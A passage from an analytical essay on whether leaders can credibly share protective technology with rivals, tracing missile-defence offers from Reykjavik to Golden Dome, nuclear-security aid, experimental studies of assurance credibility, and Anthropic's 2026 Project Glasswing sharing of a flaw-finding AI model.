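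Sharing was also a small part of the talks. The two leaders were bargaining over medium-range missiles in Europe and Asia, nuclear testing and cuts in strategic weapons as well, and Gorbachev insisted on settling everything as one package. He needed to cut military spending, which took an estimated 20 to 30% of the Soviet economy (Hunt and Reynolds). He also had something to gain if the talks failed. He reminded the Politburo that they had planned either to reach an agreement or to use the summit for "unmasking American positions".

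Reagan could have best tested the two explanations by offering both to share the shield and to keep all tests in the laboratory for ten years. If Gorbachev had still refused to discuss sharing, the tests could not have been the reason. Reagan never made this combined offer at Reykjavik, because he thought the laboratory limit would end the programme.

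## Later offers, and protective technology that rivals did share

Five years after Reykjavik, Moscow's new government asked for the kind of joint shield that Gorbachev had not wanted. On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that Russia was ready to take part in a global defence against ballistic missiles. Lepingwell, in *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, called this a radical departure from Soviet policy. American and Russian leaders kept returning to the idea for the next twenty years, but they never built a shared defence. The United States did give Moscow other protective technology, including, during the Cold War, ideas about locks for nuclear weapons. All of these dealings were between states.

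### Yeltsin's global system

Yeltsin wanted the nuclear powers to develop and operate the system together, drawing on American work on SDI and similar Soviet work. They could then cut their nuclear arsenals or give them up. The Los Angeles Times article *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System* described the proposal as "more an idea than a concrete plan". Under Yeltsin's proposal, unlike Reagan's offer, Russia would not have had to wait for the United States to hand over the shield, because Russian engineers would have helped build it and would have known how it worked.

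The American plan had also changed in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush reduced SDI to a defence against accidental launches and small attacks of up to 200 warheads. Russia had thousands, so this shield threatened its ability to retaliate much less than Reagan's would have.

Bush was cautious at first. After the two presidents discussed the proposal over lunch, he told reporters that they had "reached no decision on these matters", according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. In June they signed the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. It set up a senior group to explore a centre for sharing early warning of launches, cooperation on defence technology, and the new or amended treaties that a joint system would need. Bush announced that Dennis Ross would lead the American side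 and that the group would meet in Moscow within 30 days, according to GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). Leonard and Routh's *Military Affairs* includes the joint statements that followed in July and September.

The presidents had agreed only to explore a jointly controlled system, although the Russian analyst Alexander Savelyev wrote that November that they had agreed to "develop and deploy" one. In *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, Savelyev (1992) also reported that three teams of experts were at work. He identified the ABM Treaty as their main obstacle, because it banned even the groundwork for a nationwide defence.

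Bush had lost the presidential election nine days before Savelyev's article appeared. Bill Clinton's administration was less interested in a nationwide shield and more committed to the ABM Treaty, and it let the talks lapse. This was a mild case of the type shift problem, since nobody had broken a promise. A smaller joint project to build two satellites that would detect missile launches lasted until 2004, when the United States cancelled it before either satellite had flown.

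### A hint and a data centre

By 2000 Clinton was considering a nationwide defence himself, with 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. He needed Russia's consent to amend the ABM Treaty. In Lisbon that May, he said it would be "unethical" not to share such technology with other "civilized nations" that helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An essay from the Hoover Institution (2000) described this as a hint to Russia, and suggested that Clinton might be trying to provoke conservatives into accusing him of giving away too much. Clinton never followed the remark with a detailed offer.

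The papers that American negotiators gave the Russians were mostly about limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*, they included a proposed change to the treaty, a detailed verification plan, and replies to Russian concerns. But they also predicted that the threat from so-called rogue states would keep growing, which suggested that the United States would soon ask for a larger defence. It is hard to reassure a rival that a defence is small while warning that it will probably need to grow.

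Russia refused to amend the treaty, and Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, as two former American negotiators recall in The Washington Times (2025).

In June 2000, Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, did sign one concrete agreement, to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data from their early-warning systems. Both countries had good reason to want it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm had reached Yeltsin. The two militaries had also tried out the idea over New Year 2000, when Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado in case computer faults caused by the date change produced false warnings.

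The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued about taxes on the equipment and liability for accidents, and lost interest as their relations got worse.

### Putin's radar

In June 2007 Putin offered to share with the United States a radar that Russia rented at Gabala, in Azerbaijan. He proposed that the United States drop its plan to put a radar in the Czech Republic and ten interceptors in Poland to stop missiles from Iran. A few weeks later, he added to the offer a new radar in southern Russia, and centres in Moscow and Brussels for exchanging data.

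Unlike SDI, the Gabala radar already existed. It was well placed to spot launches from Iran but could not track a missile precisely enough to guide an interceptor, so American officials wanted it to supplement their own radar, not replace it. Russia could also have disabled a defence that relied on Gabala by stopping the data in a crisis.

That October, the American secretaries of state and defense suggested in Moscow that Russian officers might monitor the sites, and that the United States might not switch the system on until Iran had a missile that could reach Europe. Russian officials later complained that the written proposal offered less than the spoken one. The Obama administration cancelled the Polish and Czech sites in 2009 and adopted a different plan. Russia gave up the Gabala radar at the end of 2012, after Azerbaijan asked for a much higher rent. An American defence built around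 the radar would have lost it because of a rent dispute between Russia and Azerbaijan.

### Guarantees or transparency

NATO, the American-led military alliance, and Russia tried again at a summit in Lisbon in November 2010. They agreed to assess missile threats together and to study how they might cooperate on missile defence. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, proposed dividing the work by area. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. NATO refused to depend on Russia for its members' defence and wanted two separate systems that exchanged information.

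The talks then turned to whether NATO's shield threatened Russia. Russia wanted a legally binding guarantee that NATO would not use the shield against Russian long-range missiles, backed by limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors. The United States instead offered political assurances and transparency, and invited Russian experts to observe an interceptor test with their own instruments.

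A guarantee alone might not have reassured Russia for long, since the United States had recently left the ABM Treaty. Technical limits would have been stronger, because an interceptor too slow to catch a long-range missile can't threaten it, whatever a later president wants. Russia would also have had some warning if the United States began to test a faster one. In 1997 the two countries had signed agreements on limits of this kind, though these never took effect. They allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second, as long as neither country tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second.

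American politics made even the weaker assurances difficult. Congress restricted the classified information about missile defence that the administration could give Russia. In March 2012 a microphone caught Obama telling Medvedev that he would have "more flexibility" after the election. A year later his administration cancelled the fastest interceptors planned for Europe, which worried Russia most, but Russian officials kept asking for a guarantee. They had some reason to, because the United States had cancelled the interceptors unilaterally and could revive them the same way. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

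### Golden Dome

In these talks, American officials had insisted that the missile defence was not directed against Russia. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A Russian negotiator who had asked for a binding guarantee in 2011 could reasonably conclude that the request had been justified.

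The programme, now called Golden Dome, is starting with a narrower aim. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage would link existing systems to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. That stage is due in 2028, and a second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. On 1 December, Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had removed SpaceX and four other contractors from parts of the interceptor competition.

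Golden Dome's funding is less certain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could carry out Trump's whole order. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), senators who control defence spending objected in November to the Pentagon's heavy reliance on one-time funds but still proposed to add $9.4 billion. In *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, Novelly (2026) reports that a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee said the project was more of a priority for the administration than for the committee's members. A rival that expected a share of Golden Dome would therefore have to worry about Congress as well as the president.

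Nobody has promised Russia or China such a share. In The Washington Times, the two former negotiators who had defended SDI in talks with the Soviets urged Trump to include America's allies, but they did not suggest including its rivals.

Russia and China have answered mainly with the old argument that offensive and defensive weapons cannot be separated. In May 2025, Xi Jinping and Putin accused the United States of rejecting that principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (2025). A year later, the two countries called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected in particular to its aim of destroying missiles even before launch, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in August 2026 that Golden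 Dome included offensive capabilities, RIA Novosti reported in *Gatilov doubted the defensive nature of the "Golden Dome"* (2026). Gorbachev had said much the same about SDI in Geneva in 1985.

China is also working on a similar weapon. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from the ground, the first publicly known test of its kind, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile, or whether China meant the test as a reply to Golden Dome. American officials worry that the weapon could also destroy satellites, and Russia and China have a similar fear about the American system. The United States had disclosed in September that it has weapons in orbit, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) note in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based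 Weapon Test*.

In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that he saw signs of American interest in discussing strategic stability but that no such dialogue existed, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Ryabkov* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought, according to Chinese and Russian accounts relayed in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026) reported that their declaration promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Such talks could lead to limits on missile defence, but sharing the technology would be a much larger step.

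### Locks for Soviet weapons

The United States was more willing to share simpler protective technology. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech that the administration wanted the Soviets to hear.

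The Americans acted out of self-interest, since a Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer or a thief would probably land in the United States or an allied country. They shared the general idea of the locks but kept the designs and codes secret. Soviet engineers built their own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosure influenced them.

In the 1990s, Chinese specialists asked the United States for help with locks for nuclear weapons, and it declined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan to guard its nuclear weapons with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but did not give it the locks. American officials worried about revealing secrets and breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some Pakistanis feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapon. A rival might have the same fear about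 a leading AI developer's defensive software, which would be much harder to inspect than a lock.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

American help to Russia after 1991 was much more extensive. The Soviet collapse left a country that could barely pay its guards with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium to make many more. In late 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who proposed it.

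The early equipment was mostly simple, such as strong containers and better railway cars for moving warheads. Later the Americans paid for fences, alarms, radiation detectors and computer systems that kept track of nuclear material. American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories also began to work together directly soon after Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, visited its Russian counterpart at Sarov in February 1992.

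The work still involved secrets. Russian officials did not want Americans walking around their most sensitive sites, while American auditors wanted to know what American aid had bought. The two sides sometimes settled for photographs, videos and written certificates instead of inspections. Some members of Congress complained that the aid let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons.

Russia ended most of the joint work at the end of 2014, after the break over Ukraine. It kept the fences and detectors. They would need maintenance and spare parts, but the United States couldn't switch them off remotely.

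### Why some technology crossed and some did not

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain this pattern by comparing American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is. A general description was enough to give the Soviets the idea of a lock, but more complex systems require the people who built them to pass on practical know-how, which may reveal how the giver's own weapons work. Governments allow this only if both countries' scientists have built trust by working together.

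The political mood explains less. The idea reached Moscow in 1962, when its relations with Washington were terrible, but the United States would not share its locks with China in the 1990s, when relations between those two countries were much better. American laboratories had begun to work with Chinese ones, in exchanges that Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, but accusations of Chinese spying ended much of this work in 1999.

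China did receive some help with simpler matters. The American and Chinese governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, but NTI, an American non-profit group, still brings experts from the two countries together there (NTI, 2026).

The missile defence offers differed from the nuclear help in several ways. The table lists the data centre of 2000 separately because it resembles the successes but failed.

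| | Missile defence offers | Idea of locks | Security for Russian material | Launch-data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the technology exist? | Mostly not, though the Gabala radar did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could it serve attack? | Yes, a shield can blunt retaliation | Hardly, though locked weapons are safer to spread out | Hardly, though aid frees money for weapons | Hardly |
| Did the giver gain from the recipient's safety? | Somewhat, mostly against third countries | Yes, fewer unauthorized launches | Yes, less theft | Yes, fewer false alarms |
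| How much secret knowledge had to pass? | A great deal | Very little | Little for fences, more near warheads | Some, about what each side could see |
| Did delivery come before trust was needed? | No, the rival usually had to accept a shield or limits first | Yes, at once and without conditions | Mostly, in small steps | No delivery |

Carlucci worried that inspecting a shared shield would help the Soviets defeat it. That worry hardly applies to simpler equipment such as a fence, which inspectors can examine without making it much easier to climb.

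The protections also differed in whom they worked against. A shared shield would have had to stop American missiles, at least until none were left. Locks and fences protected against rogue officers and thieves, whom both governments feared. They did not protect the Soviet Union from the United States, so the Americans gave up no military advantage by sharing them. None of the successful transfers is therefore an example of a leader sharing protection that still works against itself.

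An AI developer or government might make either kind of offer. Telling a rival about a flaw in software that both use would give the rival a working repair and reveal very little secret knowledge. This resembles telling the Soviets about locks, except that the repair would also keep out the leader's own hackers. Running the rival's defences against a future, stronger AI system would be closer to sharing SDI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the case of the locks to argue that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest. It also warns that technical help could advance Chinese AI, and suggests that discussing matters such as incident reporting may be safer than working together on technical problems.

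### How much weight the comparison can bear

These cases are not a random sample. Researchers study the locks and Nunn-Lugar because something interesting happened, and there may have been many refusals to share safety technology that nobody wrote about. In nearly all of the cases, the United States was the one deciding whether to share, so they are weak evidence of how a Chinese or private leader would behave. The missile defence offers also had almost every disadvantage, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered most.

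The launch-data centre failed over taxes and liability, even though the equipment existed, the danger was shared and two presidents had signed the agreement. Nunn-Lugar survived similar legal disputes for two decades, probably because both governments cared more about it. A promise to share AI protection could also get stuck on details such as who pays if a repair crashes a rival's power grid.

Conditions also changed after 1991, when Russia was poor, its government wanted American friendship, and unsecured plutonium was widely feared. None of this would hold for a wealthy rival racing to build AI. Of the successful cases, only the locks date from when the two countries were open enemies, and in that case the Americans shared little more than an idea.

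## What experiments show about when assurances are believed

The historical cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one offer worked and another failed, but experiments can change one thing at a time. In a survey experiment, researchers show people slightly different versions of an imaginary crisis and compare their answers. In a laboratory experiment, people bargain for money. Either method can test whether people believe a stronger side that promises not to exploit its strength. However, the survey crises involve states, and the laboratory players usually represent only themselves, so the results are weak evidence about promises between firms.

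### Strength and a record of restraint

In the theoretical part of *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that strength makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less so. Others take a strong state's threats seriously because it is more likely to win a war. But the same strength lets it make new demands later, so others doubt that it will stop. One of their historical examples is Saddam Hussein, who had little reason to meet American demands in 2003 if he expected the United States to remove him anyway.

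They then tested the argument in March 2018 on a representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined that in 2025 China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to pressure American forces if it refused. Half the respondents read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and half that the United States was. Separately, half read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and half that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

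| Average change in answers | China was stronger | China had kept its deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in China's promise (0 to 4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Being strong helped China get its way here because it strengthened China's threat more than it weakened its promise. For a leader that wants only to reassure a rival, being strong would weaken the promise, and the stronger threat would be no help.

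A good record raised belief in the promise more than superior strength lowered it. But the average rose only from 1.72 to 2.06, about the middle of the scale. The average respondent still thought China might well cause trouble after getting what it wanted.

Patell and Guest's power shift problem implies that a good record should count for less once a state is much stronger. The experiment found no sign of this. If anything, the record counted for slightly more when China was stronger, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The experiment also tested only regional superiority, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The China with a bad record had both gone back on a deal and bullied a neighbour, so the results don't show which of the two made respondents suspicious.

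### When everyone can see the shift coming

China's strength did not change in that survey. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had 72 students play for money to study what people do when their opponent is about to become stronger.

In each round, one student proposed how to divide a dollar and the other accepted or refused. A refusal cost both players 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner took that dollar and every later one. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from then on. Both players knew this, so refusing in the first round was equivalent to preventive action. After each round a computer decided at random whether the game would go on, with a 70% chance of continuing for half the students and a 30% chance for the others.

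According to the model, the students in the longer game should have refused every first-round offer, even the whole dollar, because accepting it would earn them about $1.56 on average over the entire game, compared with $2.13 from the lottery. Students in the shorter game should have accepted any offer of at least 73 cents.

Once they had some practice, the students moved in the predicted direction. They refused 61% of first-round offers of 70 cents or more in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one. The longer future together made conflict more likely because the player about to become weaker had more to lose by waiting, although people often expect a long future together to make cooperation easier.

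In the longer game, the students still accepted 39% of those generous offers, although the theory predicts they would accept none. A large benefit that arrives before the shift may therefore calm a rival more often than the models predict, which is mildly encouraging for a leader that can deliver protection early. But the students might have moved closer to the theory with more practice. When they first played, they refused about as often in the shorter game as in the longer one, counting offers of every size.

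*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), which measured emotional arousal through the skin in laboratory experiments, also found that people reject offers when they expect their opponent's power to grow. People therefore act on the fear of a power shift in practice as well as in theory. But Tingley's students could not make promises to each other, so his experiment cannot show whether a promise would have reduced that fear.

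### How large a gesture has to be

A leading developer might start with a small act of good faith. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that two peaceful states can always build trust this way if they choose the right stakes, however suspicious they are at first. The first step must be large enough that a hostile state wouldn't take it just to win trust it can exploit later, but small enough that a peaceful state will risk it.

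Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They randomly assigned each player a benign or hostile type. Benign players earned most when both sides cooperated, and hostile players earned most by cheating someone who cooperated. Each pair played two rounds. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The maximum payoff in the first round varied from 20 cents to two dollars, while in the second it was always a dollar.

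Kydd's mechanism worked, but weakly. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in it were benign. When it was worth twice as much as the second, nearly 85% were, but few benign players dared to cooperate. Benign pairs did best when the first round's value was between these two, but even at the best stakes only a little over 40% of them cooperated in the second round. That figure rose to 54% when the odds were also at their best. The model predicted that every benign pair would cooperate under most of the conditions tested.

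Much of the shortfall came from excessive suspicion. Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating was the better choice for them. With good odds and middling stakes, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 cents from refusing. Those who refused also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

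Initial trust mattered too, although Kydd had argued that it need not. At the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at moderate stakes. A leader can therefore expect that a well-chosen first step, such as repairing a serious flaw it could have exploited, will often fail to convince a suspicious rival. The players had equal power, but a leader that is pulling ahead would probably find it even harder to reassure one.

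Surveys find similar suspicion. In *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans saw hostility when another country mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see goodwill when it withdrew even a large part. A leading developer could therefore lose the trust built by several generous acts through a single hostile one.

People can also interpret the same gesture differently, although the models usually assume that everyone who sees a signal knows how costly it was and draws the same conclusion from it. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who became more trusting after a costly signal were mostly those who had needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. This is a serious problem for a leader, because the officials most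 likely to argue for preventive action are probably the hardest to reassure.

### Believing words that cost nothing

People can also be too trusting. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over territory. Each person read about one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

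| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only if the country could recover it by keeping its word. Small costs of the other three kinds worked no better than no cost. Quek suggests that a weak signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one.

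Comparisons along a row of the table are safer than comparisons down a column, because the wording of the signals differs from row to row. The signals in the "no cost" column were all free, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone therefore made a difference of more than a point, which is larger than most of the effects of cost. For this reason, higher scores for tied hands within a column aren't good evidence that tied hands work better than sunk costs.

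These were threats. Sunk costs can support a threat, but in Patell and Guest's model they cannot support a promise of restraint, so the rise from 3.42 to 4.27 is not evidence that an expensive gift would reassure a rival.

In the sunk-cost survey experiment, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible, even though free threats should carry little information, since a bluffer can make them as easily as anyone else. In Quek's earlier games for money, free threats deterred 51% of players online and 56% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Paying a low sunk cost did not make threats in those games more effective, which fits the survey, where only a high sunk cost helped.

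Tingley and Walter (2011) likewise found that nonbinding talk may matter in bargaining for money, even though most models predict that it has little or no effect. In the laboratory study *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, people often kept to a settlement they were free to ignore, and so avoided a conflict. A leading developer's promise might therefore help even if nothing enforces it. But strangers who are honest when playing for a few dollars may not be when one side can gain permanent control over the other.

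### Penalties and politics at home

A public promise could bind a leader if its own citizens would punish it for breaking its word. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that citizens do punish leaders who enter a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later attempt to repeat the experiment did not find this effect. Promising to stay out of a war also differs from promising not to dominate an adversary, and Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish domination.

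The rival must also recognize that a leader would be penalized at home for breaking a promise. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, 1,404 Americans expected a foreign leader to suffer at home for not carrying out a threat, and they expected this as much in dictatorships as in democracies. If promises of this kind work like threats, an American president may therefore have no advantage over a Chinese leader in making them.

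Domestic politics can also weaken a promise before anyone breaks it. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) uses a survey experiment across several countries to study how American politics affects belief in promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Polarisation among the American public reduced foreign trust whether Republicans or Democrats were in power, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. This fits the type shift problem, since people seem to worry about who might govern next as well as who governs now. Rivals have less reason than allies to trust the United States.

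### Officials and AI scenarios

Most of these respondents were ordinary citizens or students. Cebul and colleagues found similar results among the people in their sample who most resembled policymakers. Quek also cites an experiment in which a very senior group responded to costly signals much as the public did. But in other research that Cebul and colleagues describe, elites tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. Governments may therefore behave more like Tingley's practised players, and act earlier against a growing threat than the average participant did.

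Experiments that mention AI have so far not tested when people believe assurances. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about an arms race on Americans. One message reduced by 27% their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 readers of an online forum estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, about half of them after imagining that China had made an AI breakthrough. The group was very small and unusual, and the scenario included no assurance.

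### How to test the offer directly

No study seems to have offered people a shared protective system. A laboratory game could offer one, using the numbers from the earlier worked example. The rival starts with 100 points and knows that the leader is about to become much stronger. It can act early and keep 80 points, or wait. If it waits, a benign leader leaves it with all 100, while an aggressive leader can take everything. The researchers make half the leaders aggressive by giving them 60 points for exploiting the rival. The protective system would let an exploited rival keep 65 points.

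Each pair would play one of five versions:

- The leader offers nothing.
- The leader promises to hand over the shield after it becomes stronger.
- The leader makes the same promise and loses a deposit of 30 points if it breaks it.
- The leader hands over the shield at once but can switch it off later.
- The leader hands over the shield at once and cannot take it back.

Before choosing, the rivals would estimate the chance that their leader was aggressive, and would earn a small bonus for accuracy. Their estimates would separate trust in the leader from confidence in the shield.

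In theory, only the permanent shield should persuade rivals to wait, and it should do so without increasing their trust in the leader. The deposit should fail because an aggressive leader gains twice as much by forfeiting it. The earlier experiments suggest that real players would trust the bare promise and the deposit more than the theory predicts. If they trusted the switchable shield almost as much as the permanent one, a leader could use it to calm its rivals without binding itself, then betray them later.

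The researchers would need about 170 pairs for each version to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of rivals who wait. They should also try stronger shields, because waiting behind this one is only slightly better on average than acting early, and a cautious player might not risk waiting. They could also test a version in which the shield's owner can use it to attack. They could then repeat the game with government officials and with security staff at AI companies, telling some participants that the leader is a foreign state and others that it is a competing firm.

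## What happened when AI developers shared protective systems in 2026

Researchers have not yet tested a shared protective system in an experiment, but Anthropic offered one to real competitors in April 2026, when Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a model that could find flaws in their software. This is weaker evidence than an experiment in one respect, because Anthropic chose the recipients and nobody has compared them with similar companies it left out. But the recipients had valuable systems at stake rather than the few dollars at stake in an experiment, and in June the American government tested the offer in a way Anthropic had not planned.

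### What the partners received

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose system, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment company Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the price as $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The company committed up to $100 million in credits to cover this cost, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

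Anthropic offered protection to other firms as a service. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models themselves, so competitors will evidently accept protection from a leader. They had little reason to refuse, because a partner could try the model on one program, check whether the flaws it reported were real, and stop if they were not. Gorbachev would have had to let the Americans test in space before he received anything, whereas Google risked little more than showing Anthropic's model some of its code.

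These three companies were also unusual competitors. Each sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and all three, along with Nvidia, have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Anthropic runs its models on their chips and in their data centres, so an intruder in Google's cloud could hurt Anthropic too. This dependence makes the offer easier to believe, but it also makes the offer weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a competitor it did not depend on.

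### Why Anthropic limited access

In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted the most important defenders to repair their software first. In June, it estimated that those models were 6 to 12 months away and that some developers might release them without any safeguards.

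Anthropic could give only some organisations a head start, so it had to decide which mattered most. When it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

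This is a sensible way to protect the public, but it gives a rival very little to rely on. However badly it needed help, a rival would qualify only if many people used its products, and it could lose its claim if those customers left.

### Competitors who were left out

OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not among the launch partners. Anthropic has said that OpenAI would be welcome in principle but gave no date or terms, so the statement commits Anthropic to very little.

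Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project may break American antitrust law for two main reasons. First, the partners share technical information and best practices in a private group, and the Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be illegal even when nobody fixes prices. Second, the group excludes competitors. Google can secure its browser while smaller rivals wait, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms do not. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, the excluded companies will be less prepared for attacks.

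The second objection is legally weaker if Anthropic chose the partners alone, because a company is usually free to choose its customers. An agreement among the partners to keep others out would be more serious, but Singh does not show that one existed. The commercial advantage is real in either case. Singh also repeats a suspicion that the secrecy was partly marketing, and recalls that OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and that its eventual release did little harm.

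Singh suggests a mild remedy. Anthropic could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether a planned collaboration is legal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several such letters to companies that wanted to cooperate on medical supplies. A letter could limit what the partners share and how long they keep exclusive access. It would make a later lawsuit much less likely, though still possible.

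### The request in Singapore

Anthropic gave the Chinese think tank that asked for Mythos a much firmer answer than it gave OpenAI. The request came in Singapore at a closed meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, in which people without official authority discuss matters that governments may take up later. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times article, reports that American officials told the newspaper Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and that the request alarmed staff of the White House's National Security Council. Keegan notes in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* that the US Treasury had itself been scrambling to get access.

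This account of China's reaction comes from American officials, who may have overestimated Beijing's part in it. If they are right, somebody in the Chinese government wanted Mythos enough to let a think tank ask an American company for it. Gorbachev never asked for a share of Reagan's shield, and the difference may be that Mythos already worked.

Anthropic had good reasons to refuse. It could hardly have checked how the model was used once it was in Chinese hands, and it prohibits all use of its products in China. But the refusal meant that Glasswing did nothing directly to reassure the state most likely to fear American AI. Glasswing tested sharing among friendly firms and allied governments. Because nobody made an offer to an adversary, it provides almost no evidence about whether one would be believed.

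### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After about a month, most of the first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its engineers thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. These figures come from Anthropic, but the partners could check them against their own code.

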